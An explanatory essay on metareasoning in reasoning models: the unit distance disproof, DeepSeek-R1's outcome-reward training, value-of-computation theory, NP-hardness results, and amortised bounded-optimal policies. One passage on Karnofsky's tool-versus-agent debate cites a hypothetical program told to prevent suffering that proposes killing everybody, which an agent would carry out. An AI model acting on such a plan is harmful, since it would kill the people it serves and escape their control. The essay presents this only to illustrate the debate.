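# Can trained reasoning models direct their own thinking in depth, although choosing computations optimally is intractable?

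## Background: tools, agents and the choice of what to compute

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. This intermediate text includes attempts, checks and false starts. A hard question nearly always allows more calculation than there is time for, so only some of it can be done. People can decide in advance which calculations to run and when to stop, or the model can decide as it works. How well it can do this affects both what such systems will achieve and how closely people can supervise them.

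In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He built examples from a square grid in which the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture with arrangements that have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0. This was a general-purpose reasoning model, and no outside program guided it through a list of proof strategies. It had to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, which branch of mathematics to use, when to abandon an attempt, and when it had finished.

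In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues checked the proof and gave their impressions of how the model found it. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, noted that the model spent most of its chain of thought looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture was true. He wrote that it went through a great many ideas quickly and, once it reached the crucial one, worked towards the proof quite methodically.

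That sounds like a system managing its own thinking, but the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, the version released to the public, is a summary, so readers cannot use it to count the dead ends. It does contain passages about where to look, such as an early remark that any loophole must lie in the quantifiers or the formulation. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, also raised the possibility that a lot of additional thought goes on behind each written step, in which case even the raw text would be a partial record.

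This story involves two problems. The object level is the problem being solved, here the mathematical one about points and distances. The metalevel is the problem of choosing which computation to run next and when to stop and answer. In chess, the object level is which move to play, and the metalevel is which moves to examine further before playing one. A metalevel policy is a rule that maps the current state of thinking to the next computation or to stopping. Every program has one, even if it only runs a fixed list of steps and prints the result.

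People often supply part of the policy. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for some fifty years. According to Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI's staff told the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem before considering giving up, and to share the work among up to 64 parallel agents. People therefore set the minimum thinking time, which the model filled. Any claim about how well a model directs itself has to exclude what the prompt contributed.

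### Karnofsky's tool and Branwen's reply

The debate over how much an AI system should choose for itself is older than reasoning models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group working on the dangers of advanced AI, for overlooking a distinction between tools and agents. His example of a tool in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, which the driver can take or ignore.

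Karnofsky described tools and agents as following two-step instructions. The first step, which both share, is to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions scored well. An agent executes A. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can use the tool's second step instead of the agent's, and he thought most or all modern software allowed this. He also suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence in general consists of listing options and scoring them before acting.

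A later post, *Tools versus agents*, shows why the distinction matters with the example of a program asked to prevent human suffering. The program produces two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. By Karnofsky's definitions, a tool lists both plans for a person to read, while an agent carries out whichever scored higher.

Karnofsky had already answered the objection that scoring options may require new data, and that gathering data is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool takes its data, D, as fixed, perhaps with a few pre-approved ways of fetching more, and that it can display a proposal to collect further data if that would help. This answer deals with information from outside the program. But even when D is fixed, the program must choose in step one which routes to score, how carefully to score them, and when to stop. *Reply to Holden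 on 'Tool AI'* classed such systems as "planning Oracles", a fair reminder that they plan before they display anything.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that even a pure question-answering system gains from these inner choices, which he calls "actions internal to a computation". A neural network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on (attention), compute for longer on hard inputs than on easy ones (adaptive computation), and learn when to read from a memory and when to write to it.

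The gain arises because most cases are easy and extra work on them is wasted. A system that gives every case the same effort therefore does too much work on the easy ones and too little on the hard ones. Branwen compares varying the effort to running a medical trial that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Such a trial can often end after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. He then argues more broadly that agents can do anything tools can and more.

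His evidence is good for the narrow claim that choosing what to compute helps, since networks with attention and adaptive computation outperform networks without them. However, he stretches the word "action" rather far. An attention layer calculates its weights by a fixed formula in a single pass, which need not involve looking ahead. His examples therefore don't show how far ahead a network can look when choosing what to compute.

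### How a reasoning model learns

With reasoning models, many of these choices moved into written text. When OpenAI presented its o1 model in September 2024, the announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, described a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, to break hard steps into simpler ones and to try another approach when the current one was failing. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a model that newer ones have long since overtaken, but the procedure is still a good one to learn from. Its simplest version, which produced a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, goes like this:

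1. Start from a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict the next piece of text from a huge collection of web pages and e-books.
2. Give it a question whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem with a definite result or a coding task with test cases. A short template asks for the reasoning first and the answer after it.
3. Sample 16 attempts at the same question. Sampling is random, so the chains of thought differ.
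4. Check the final answers. An attempt earns reward for being right and for keeping to the template. Nobody grades the reasoning in between.
5. Adjust the network so that the attempts that beat the group's average become more likely and the ones that fell short become less likely.
6. Repeat with new questions, 32 at a time, for 10,400 rounds. That comes to some five million attempts.

The fifth step needs a number for how much better or worse than its siblings an attempt was. If attempt $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its "advantage" is

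$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving the template aside, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average score is then 0.25, and each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training therefore pushes the network more strongly towards each success than away from each failure. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every score equals the average and the network learns nothing from the question. Further terms in the formula stop the network from changing too much at once.

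This is training by outcome reward, a signal that depends only on whether the final result is right. (DeepSeek gave the reward for layout the same weight, but that reward concerns only the form of an attempt, not the quality of its reasoning.) The whole attempt receives one number, so if doubling back after a dead end is more frequent in successful attempts than in failed ones, training makes it more common, even though nothing rewards it directly. Rewarding correct answers can therefore shape a metalevel policy.

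Training certainly changed R1-Zero's policy. Its accuracy on a 2024 American competition for strong school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, with a jump when the developers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 tokens (word fragments) to 65,536. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in its reflections. Guo and colleagues call this an "aha moment" and print an example in which the model stops partway through some algebra to recheck its steps. The frequency of "wait" is weak evidence on its own that the model learned when to recheck its steps, since a model can use the word more often without getting better at judging when to do so.

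R1-Zero's reasoning also mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a further round of supervised training, and a second stage of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Because of these additions, R1-Zero shows the effect of outcome reward more clearly than R1 does, though not in isolation. Its pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the network had probably been trained on plenty of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

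### Grades of self-direction, and what depth means

Self-direction is a system's control over its own computation. It comes in three grades, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

The lowest grade is choosing how long to think, which strictly requires only a sense of when to stop. DeepSeek-R1 did this to some extent, using fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, although Guo and colleagues found that it still overthought easy questions.

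The next kind of choice is which line of thought to pursue, drop or resume, which Shankar saw in the unit distance case. This is more demanding because the system has to compare the prospects of several lines. Resuming is probably the hardest part, since the system has to keep an abandoned idea available and recognize when a later finding has made it promising again.

A system at the highest grade sets subgoals that reach outside the computation, such as obtaining a data set, running an experiment or getting more computing time. DeepSeek-R1's design ruled this grade out, because the model could not use even a calculator or a search engine. Karnofsky's rule that a tool takes its data as fixed has much the same effect. A system at this grade already acts on the world to think better, so a metalevel choice starts to look like the kind of action Karnofsky wanted to leave to people.

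The depth of self-direction is separate from its grade. Self-direction is shallow if it looks one step ahead or follows fixed habits, and deep if it weighs sequences of future computations and adapts to new tasks. A system that often switches between lines of thought may still be following a crude habit, such as dropping any idea that has produced nothing after a page. Experiments can test for both lookahead and adaptation.

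The first half concerns how many future computations a policy considers when choosing what to compute. A computation is worth running if the expected improvement to the final decision outweighs the time and compute it uses. A myopic policy values each computation as if it were the last one allowed. If one computation is useless by itself but a second is impossible without it, a myopic policy runs neither. A deep policy runs the first to make the second possible, and skips both if an experimenter reduces the compute budget so that the second no longer fits. This reduction lets an experiment distinguish a deep policy from one that runs the first computation regardless of whether the second is possible.

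The unit distance problem has this shape. Erdős's grid rests on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi with a and b whole. The natural next step is to replace them with a richer number system of the same kind. As Will Sawin explains in the remarks by Alon and colleagues, any one fixed choice gives exactly the bound Erdős already had, so trying one gives no hint that the number system matters. The bound improves only with an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once looked for a counterexample himself, had considered using such a sequence, but found the prospect frightening and notes that the approach often fails. The model may have reached the idea because it judged what lay beyond the unpromising step, or because it keeps going where people give up. Thomas Bloom leans towards the second explanation in his comments, but the proof is consistent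 with both, and a single success cannot show which is right.

The second half of the definition is about transfer. Suppose a model learned to manage its thinking on competition mathematics and is then given a task where different computations are worth doing, perhaps because the first idea is usually right and checking it takes a lot of computation. A model with a deep policy changes how much it computes and in what order, without further training, whereas a model that has only learned a set of habits keeps applying them unchanged. A high score on the new task is not enough to show this kind of transfer, since the model may just know the subject. A policy can also meet one half of the definition but not the other, for instance by looking many computations ahead only in chess, so depth is a matter of degree.

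There are two opposing answers to whether trained reasoning models can have deep self-direction. Neither has a canonical statement, so we must reconstruct both from work that is mostly about other questions.

On the first view, a system that has to answer in reasonable time can only look one step ahead or fall back on habit, because choosing computations optimally is usually intractable, meaning that it takes more computation than is realistically available. The system's self-direction therefore stays shallow, however hard the problems it solves.

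On the second view, reinforcement learning on long reasoning amortises the choice of what to compute. It does the hard calculation during training and leaves the network with a learned rule that replaces that calculation at run time and takes little compute. Such a rule can direct thinking in depth without the network having to compute anything intractable.

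## The case that intractability keeps self-direction shallow

A chess program could look ahead along billions of lines of play, while a human player, as far as anyone can tell, examines a few dozen at most. In *Defining Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) describes the player's problem as "What is worth thinking about?" For instance, a player would waste time working out how to punish a blunder that the opponent will almost certainly never make.

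Researchers began to treat the choice of computations as a decision problem in the 1960s. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) recounts that J. E. Matheson applied the theory of the value of information to calculations. That theory values a measurement by how much it is expected to improve a later decision. The statistician I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea in 1968 as a way to control search in chess. He later used the name "Type II rationality" for maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. In the 1980s Eric Horvitz and others developed the idea for programs that reason under time pressure. Russell and Wefald then formulated the problem of choosing a whole sequence of computations, and in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* they used a simplified version to control a program that plays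 Othello.

All of them relied on the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the final decision minus a penalty for the computing used. By this measure, a computation is wasted if its result cannot change the player's move, either alone or together with later results. Studying a move that looks poor can still be worthwhile if there is a fair chance that it will turn out to be the best one.

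### The metalevel decision problem

Hay and colleagues consider a system that has to pick one of several options and can first run computations, such as simulated games, to learn more about them. Their metalevel decision problem has these parts:

- A state is the list of results so far, which starts out empty.
- In any state the system can run another computation. This costs $c$ and adds one result to the list.
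- It can also stop, which pays the best current estimate. If $\mu_i(s)$ is the expected utility of option $i$ given the results in state $s$, stopping pays $\max_i \mu_i(s)$.

A metalevel policy $\pi$ picks a computation or stops in every state. Starting from state $s$, it is worth

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of computations the policy runs before stopping and $S_N$ is the state it stops in. Both depend on chance, because the results do. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value from every state.

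Hay and colleagues proved that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$. The value of perfect information is what the system would gain, on average, from learning every option's utility without any computation. A single run can be much longer than the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the other is equally likely to have a success rate of one third or two thirds. If $c$ is small enough, the optimal policy keeps simulating the second option as long as its counts of successes and failures differ by at most one, which can continue past any fixed number of simulations.

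Finding the optimal policy means working out what each computation might reveal, what would then be worth computing, and so on. The myopic policy avoids this by looking only one computation ahead. For a computation $E$ that would lead from state $s$ to a new state $s'$, it calculates

$$Q^m(s, E) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i(s')\right] - c$$

and compares the highest such number with $\max_i \mu_i(s)$, the payoff from stopping now. If no computation beats stopping, it stops. This only requires averaging over the possible results of one computation at a time.

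The myopic policy tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes the results of more than one computation. Hay and colleagues proved that it never keeps computing when the optimal policy would stop, though the two may choose different computations.

### An example with two options

Suppose option A is worth 0.7 for certain. Option B is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its probability of success is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each simulation of B subtracts 0.005 from the final payoff and succeeds with the same probability as B. After $s$ successes in $n$ simulations, the estimate of B's value is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. This is 1/2 before any simulations, 2/3 if the first simulation succeeds and 3/4 if the second does too.

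The myopic policy compares stopping now with running exactly one simulation. Stopping means choosing A, which yields 0.7. A successful simulation would raise B's estimated value only to 2/3, still below 0.7, and a failed one would lower it to 1/3. The system would choose A either way, so the simulation would only reduce its net reward by 0.005. The myopic policy therefore stops at once.

A better plan is to simulate B once and, if that succeeds, to simulate it again:

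| Results | Probability | Simulations | Final choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1/2 | 1 | A | 0.7 |
| Success, then failure | 1/6 | 2 | A | 0.7 |
| Two successes | 1/3 | 2 | B | 0.75 |

The plan gains 0.05 with probability 1/3, or about 0.0167 on average. It always runs the first simulation and runs the second with probability 1/2, so it runs 1.5 on average. Each simulation subtracts 0.005, so the average deduction is 0.0075. Thinking is worth about 0.009 more than stopping.

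Oddly, the myopic policy would happily continue from the last row of the table. After two successes, a third simulation either lifts B to 0.8 or sends the system back to A, which raises the expected payoff from 0.75 to 0.775 for a cost of 0.005. Adding this step to the plan brings its total advantage to nearly 0.016. The myopic policy never gets that far, because the first simulation is useless by itself. (The unit distance problem had the same shape, on a much larger scale.)

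The sums are small because A is already a good choice. Even perfect knowledge of B's success rate would add only 0.045 on average, so the optimal policy runs an average of at most nine simulations.

### How hard the exact problem is

This example is easy to solve exactly, but the problem becomes hard when a system has to divide its effort among many things. Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do, and *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) shows that three problems of this kind are NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case of any one of them would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems in scheduling, packing and routing, for which nobody has found one. "Fast" here means in polynomial time, so that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

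Their first case is dividing time among separate problems. A newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. It has default routes for each city and a program that can improve them if it gets enough time. The company knows in advance how much any amount of computing will save in each city. With five hours, it can save 2.5 units by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it does best to drop both of those cities and spend all its time on the third, which saves 4 units.

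To prove that this is hard in general, Conitzer and Sandholm start from the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some selection of items with given weights and values stays within a weight limit and reaches a target value. They turn each item into a problem on which computing yields nothing for as many steps as the item's weight, then one unit per step until the total equals the item's value. The time available is the weight limit plus the target value. Reaching the target uses at least as many productive steps as the target value, so the fruitless steps must fit within the weight limit. Any method that always divided the time optimally would therefore also solve the knapsack problem. A proposed division is also easy to check, which makes the problem NP-complete.

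This matters less in practice than it sounds. Conitzer and Sandholm note that they proved only weak NP-completeness, a kind of hardness that may disappear when the numbers are modest. If time is divided into whole steps, a program can tabulate the best total for one problem, then for two, and so on, for every possible number of steps. The work grows roughly with the number of problems times the square of the number of steps. This is feasible for five hours, or even for the 65,536 tokens that DeepSeek-R1-Zero could use, though not when the number of steps has fifty digits.

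The second case is choosing which options to evaluate. Suppose a robot can dig at one of three sites or stay put for a payoff of 1. The first site has a 1/8 chance of holding gold, worth 5; the second has a 1/2 chance of holding silver, worth 3; and the third has a 1/2 chance of holding copper, worth 2. Testing for gold or copper takes 2 units of time, and testing for silver takes 3. With 5 units available, the best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there is none. Finding the best plan for problems of this kind is NP-hard even if each option allows only one test, with two possible results, and every final value is −1, 0 or 1.

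In this example, though, a myopic policy, which looks only one step ahead, does as well as the best plan. Testing for silver raises the robot's expected payoff by 0.5, compared with about 0.32 for gold and 0.25 for copper, so the policy starts with silver. It then picks gold or copper as the best plan does. One-step lookahead can get many cases right even when that kind of problem is intractable in general.

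The third case is choosing tests to identify the state of the world, and here the paper's example shows a myopic policy choosing badly. A robot has stopped at a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. Any other move destroys the robot, so it must be certain before it acts. It can check whether it is inside a building, drop something and listen for it to land, or see whether it can walk around the gap. If it has time for one test, it should check for the building, because neither of the other tests can make it certain on its own. If it has time for two, it should drop something first and choose the second test based on what it hears. That plan is worth 5/12. A myopic policy still checks for the building first, which is worth only 1/3.

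Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing tests like this is PSPACE-hard in general. PSPACE covers every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers generally believe that its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The proof relies on tests whose results are partly random, so a plan must specify what to do after every possible sequence of results. When the true state determines every test result, they prove only NP-hardness.

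All three results assume a fixed limit on computation, so they apply most directly to a reasoning model with a fixed token budget. The metalevel decision problem of Hay and colleagues instead penalizes each computation, and Conitzer and Sandholm left the complexity of that version for later research.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) contains a result that looks more encouraging at first. It considers a planner that must decide at each moment whether to think for one more step or act on its current plan. For example, a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching can find a better route by calculating for longer, but the delay may leave it in the storm. Lin proved that making these decisions optimally is at most polynomially harder than solving the planning problem with the rover's own planning program. The proof runs that program to the end, records every intermediate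 configuration, and then solves a larger planning problem whose states combine the rover's situation with one of those configurations.

This does not contradict PSPACE-hardness. Lin's planner decides only whether to think, while its program fixes the order of its thoughts, and "polynomially harder" is relative to a full run of that program, which may already take far too long. Lin in fact calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical", for three reasons:

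1. It costs appreciably more than solving the planning problem. The planner then has to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which is a further problem with costs of its own, and so on in an infinite regress.
2. Setting up the metalevel problem may require running the planning program to the end. By then there is nothing left to save.
3. The proof assumes that the planner knows in advance how its own calculation will unfold. Without that knowledge, it faces a reinforcement learning problem, which is harder still.

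Russell and Subramanian similarly wrote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that full metalevel rationality is "seldom useful", because metalevel computations take time and the metalevel problem is often harder than the object-level one. They accepted that simple approximations had worked well in practice, but saw no reason to think these were optimal in any sense.

Godara and Alemán (2024) encounter the same problem in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, which studies people or programs that choose repeatedly between options with unknown success rates. Before each choice, the planner can use computation to extend a tree of possible futures, one piece at a time. The best next computation depends on which parts of the tree the planner has already built, and the number of possible partial trees grows exponentially with the size of the full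 tree. Working backwards through all of them is, in their words, "hopelessly infeasible".

### From intractable to shallow

The argument for the shallow view takes these results and draws a conclusion about AI systems. No author appears to have drawn that conclusion about AI tools or reasoning models, so what follows is a reconstruction:

1. A system directs its thinking in depth only if it weighs sequences of future computations.
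2. Finding the best sequence is usually intractable.
3. A system that has to answer in reasonable time must therefore approximate.
4. Any approximation that is cheap enough either values each computation as if it were the last or follows a fixed habit.
5. Reasoning models have to answer in reasonable time, so their self-direction is shallow.

The first premise comes from the definition of depth, although it doesn't specify when the weighing has to happen. The hardness results support the second premise well, but they concern the worst cases. An NP-hard problem can have many easy cases, and nobody has shown that the questions people ask reasoning models resemble the hard ones. The need to approximate then follows.

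The argument is weakest at its fourth premise, that a tractable approximation has to be myopic or habitual. The hardness proofs concern methods that find the exact optimum every time, so they do not rule out a fast method that looks ten computations ahead and usually comes close. The knapsack problem, for example, is NP-complete, but programs can get within one per cent of the best packing, or within any other margin, in polynomial time. Conitzer and Sandholm say that they do not mean their results as an argument against metareasoning, and they list fast approximate methods as a topic for future research.

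### Affordable methods that look further ahead

The two-option example is a counterexample of sorts, because any laptop can solve it exactly, with full lookahead over dozens of computations. Hay and colleagues proved that when only one option is uncertain in this way, the optimal policy never runs more than $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ simulations, where $\lambda$ is the value of the certain option. Here that comes to 0.21/0.005 − 3, or 39. Only the numbers of successes and failures matter, so there are just 820 states to consider. A program can start from the states with 39 simulations, where stopping is always best, and work backwards to the beginning. The time this takes grows with the square of $1/c$, so dividing $c$ by ten makes the calculation about a hundred times longer.

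With many uncertain options, the exact calculation soon becomes too large. Hay and colleagues therefore propose a blinkered policy, in which the system plans any number of computations ahead, but all on the same option. For each option, it calculates how much it could gain by studying that option alone for as long as seems worthwhile, with the best other option as a fallback. It then runs the first computation of the most valuable plan and recalculates. Each of these smaller problems is like the two-option example, so solving them takes a manageable amount of computation. In that example, the blinkered policy is optimal because only B needs simulating.

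In tests on problems with 25 uncertain options and a wide range of penalties for each computation, the blinkered policy clearly beat every other policy. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it quickly reached states in which no single simulation could change its choice. The researchers also used a similar estimate in Pachi, a strong Go program. A simple formula put an upper limit on the value of giving one move a batch of further simulations. On a small board, with 10,000 simulated games per move, the modified program won up to 64% of its games against the original.

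Godara and Alemán found another way to look further ahead without considering every sequence of computations. They proved that in their setting the optimal policy never performs a sequence that leaves its next choice unchanged. A program can therefore search for the shortest sequences that would change the choice and ignore what comes after them. They also proved that extending the tree never lowers the planner's estimate of an option, which helps determine when to give up the search. The result is still an approximation, but the sequences can be several computations long.

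Conitzer and Sandholm mention in a footnote that dividing time among problems is solvable in polynomial time if the performance profiles (the curves showing the gain from each amount of computing) are concave, meaning that each extra hour on a problem gains no more than the hour before. Exact metareasoning can therefore be tractable, but this case is less useful to critics of the argument than it first appears. The optimal solution is to give each hour to whichever problem gains most from it, which a myopic policy already does, so looking further ahead adds nothing when returns are diminishing.

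That leaves the regress. It looks fatal if every decision about thinking needs a further decision at least as large, but some such decisions are tiny. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, study a calculation whose value after $t$ seconds is $1 - e^{-kt}$, where $k$ is the rate of improvement, and a delay that costs $c$ per second. The best time to stop is when the gain from another second equals its cost:

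$$t^* = -\frac{\ln(c/k)}{k}$$

With $k = 0.1$ and $c = 0.04$, this gives 9.16 seconds. If the situation becomes twice as urgent, $c$ rises to 0.08 and the result falls to 2.23 seconds. Horvitz and Breese also count the time it takes to evaluate the formula, 0.01 seconds in their example. This time is small and constant, so there is no point in deliberating about whether to spend it. In a 2016 review of the field, Russell describes their result as covering cases where the object level is so restricted that the metalevel problem takes constant time. The regress thus stops at the first level that can be settled quickly without further thought, though in this example that depends on knowing $k$ in advance.

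### Why approximations may still end up myopic

Someone who holds the shallow view can accept all of these methods and point out that each assumes a lot about the problem. The table of 820 states requires known probabilities and results that can be summarized by two counts. The blinkered policy requires each computation to give information about only one option. Horvitz and Breese's method requires returns that diminish smoothly at a known rate.

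None of this holds in mathematical research. A lemma may help with several proof strategies or rule several out. An approach can yield nothing for a long time and then solve the whole problem, and this pattern of progress is what made dividing time as hard as the knapsack problem. Conitzer and Sandholm thought the pattern was common in ordinary computing too, since many programs have a setup phase with no visible progress. Nobody can tell a model beforehand how likely an idea is to work, either.

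In general, a system cannot even choose its computations optimally by scoring each line of thought separately and following the highest score. Hay and colleagues show this with three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal odds, while the third has a known value. The system can learn the exact value of the first or the second, but each examination subtracts 0.2 from the final value. If the third is worth 0, the system should examine the first, because finding that it is worth 1.5 would change the system's choice, whereas learning only the second's value would not. If the third is worth 1, the system should examine the second, which might be worth 0.75 more or 0.75 less than the third. The order in which to examine the first two options therefore depends on the value of the third, even though the first two are unchanged.

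Without helpful structure, the number of cases a system must consider grows exponentially with how far it looks ahead. Suppose it can choose among ten computations at every step and each has two possible results. Looking one step ahead means considering 20 cases, three steps means 8,000, and five steps means 3.2 million. Each case takes time that the system could have spent on the problem itself, so even a good forecast of where its thinking will lead may not be worth the time it takes.

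Researchers who faced the harder problems mostly fell back on short lookahead. After analyzing optimal metareasoning, Lin adopts a "meta-myopic assumption", under which the planner values its next step of thinking as if it were the last. Godara and Alemán observe that most recent studies used greedy or approximate solutions or considered only small problems. Even Hay and colleagues used their new estimate only for the first move of each simulated game of Go. For later moves, where a result matters only through its effect on the first, they proposed nothing better than the existing rule.

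Myopia often does little harm, which also supports the shallow view. Russell and Wefald showed that it is wrong in general to treat a search step as the last one. Yet their Othello program used this assumption and soundly beat a standard search program with the same evaluation function, while examining far fewer positions. Lin also reports good results despite the meta-myopic assumption, and explains that the planner recalculates at every step and so can still think later.

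That explanation does not apply very well to answering questions. A rover that stops thinking too soon takes one step, observes its surroundings and can think again, whereas a model that stops too soon has already given its answer. Recalculating at every step does not help in the two-option example, because the myopic policy stops before the first simulation and there is no later step. One-step lookahead is likely to do the most harm on problems that require a single answer and several computations that are useless on their own, as many problems in mathematics do.

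So the fourth premise is a reasonable expectation, though not a theorem, for a system that has to work out the value of thinking from scratch, on an unfamiliar problem, without knowing which computations tend to help. But the rest of the argument needs the premise to hold for reasoning models, which do not start from scratch. Lin's third obstacle was that a planner that doesn't know how its own calculations unfold would face a reinforcement learning problem, which a rover has no time to solve when a sandstorm is approaching. Developers of reasoning models do the reinforcement learning beforehand, over millions of attempts.

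## The case that training removes the need to compute the value of thinking

If training has given a system a rule that picks good computations, the system can follow the rule without calculating the value of any of them. Amortisation makes this possible, whereas the argument for shallow self-direction assumes that a system works out the value of thinking as it thinks. Printed tables of logarithms worked in much the same way, in that someone did the long calculations once and later users only had to look up a number.

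The reply that follows from this idea is also a reconstruction, pieced together from research on language models, mail sorting, tornado forecasts and models of the brain.

### Optimising the program

The oldest part of this case is bounded optimality. A program has this property if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. Russell and Subramanian adopted it as a goal for AI in 1995 because the older standards were impossible to meet. Perfect rationality requires the best action at every moment, with no allowance for the time it takes to find one. Metalevel rationality has the same flaw, since it requires the best sequence of computations for each decision. Designers choose only the program, which then generates the actions and computations.

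Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the average score of program $l$ on that machine across a range of environments $\mathbf{E}$, including whatever it loses by thinking for too long. A bounded-optimal program is then

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory, for example, can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Very few of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best average result against a given group of opponents under tournament rules, although nobody knows which one. That program uses its time sensibly, because losing on time counts against it.

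Russell and Subramanian did find bounded-optimal programs for a much simpler machine, a simulated mail sorter that reads the postcode on each letter with neural networks. The slower networks are more accurate, but the next letter may arrive at any moment. The sorter can run several of its 40 networks in turn and acts on the answer from the best one that has finished. An algorithm uses the distribution of arrival times to work out beforehand which networks to run and in what order, and the sorter follows that sequence for every letter. When about six letters arrived per minute, the best sequence scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware.

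The sorter never calculates whether another network is worth running, yet the order in which it runs them reflects how they work together. A quick, inaccurate network can go first so that the sorter has an answer in case of an early arrival, even if a better answer usually replaces it.

### Solving the two-option example in advance

The same approach works on the example with options A and B, where a myopic policy stops before its first simulation. A computer can work backwards once through all 820 combinations of successes and failures and store whether to simulate or stop at each one. Each decision takes one bit, so the table fits in 103 bytes.

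At run time, the system looks up its counts. The entry is "simulate" when there are no results yet and after an initial success. After an initial failure it is "stop", and the system takes A. The system therefore runs a first simulation that is useful only because a second may follow, without estimating the value of anything. The lookup also ends the regress, because it takes a tiny, fixed amount of time.

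Someone who holds the shallow view could object that the table is a fixed habit and that future computations were weighed elsewhere. Looking at behaviour is more useful, and there the table passes only half of the test for a deep policy, because it cannot adapt when circumstances change. If each simulation carried a penalty of 0.02 instead of 0.005, the best policy would be to take A at once, but a system with the old table would still start simulating. Adding the penalty as an input solves this but makes the table bigger.

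The number of states grows quickly. One uncertain option gives 820 states, five options with up to 24 simulations between them give 131 million, and 25 options with up to 39 simulations give more than $10^{25}$. Nobody can fill in a table that large. The stored rule has to be far smaller than the table and still work in states that nobody has solved, so finding it is a task for machine learning.

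Russell and Subramanian had already proved a modest result about learning the sorter's networks from examples. If each learned network falls at most $\epsilon$ short of the best possible network with the same running time, and estimates of the networks' quality have errors of at most $\epsilon_q$, then the resulting program scores within $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$ of the bounded-optimal one. For suitably learnable classes of rules, the number of examples needed to achieve this with high probability grows only polynomially as the permitted errors shrink. The learning takes place outside the sorter, much as developers train a reasoning model and then fix its weights.

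### Learning which computations to run

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, applied machine learning to the metalevel problem directly. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, relies on two numbers that are much easier to calculate than the true value of a computation. One is the gain from running a single computation and then deciding, which is usually too low because it ignores what might follow. The other is the gain from learning everything for free, which is too high. Leaving costs aside, the gain from computing and then continuing optimally lies between them, and the method learns roughly where:

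1. For each available computation, calculate the myopic value of information ($\text{VOI}_1$), the value of perfect information ($\text{VPI}$), and the value of perfect information about only the part of the problem that this computation concerns ($\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}$).
2. Combine them into a score, $w_1 \text{VOI}_1 + w_2 \text{VPI} + w_3 \text{VPI}_{\text{sub}} - w_4\,\text{cost}$. The first three weights add up to 1. The weight on cost is at least 1, because one computation may lead to others that also cost something.
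3. Run the computation with the highest score, or stop if no score is above zero.
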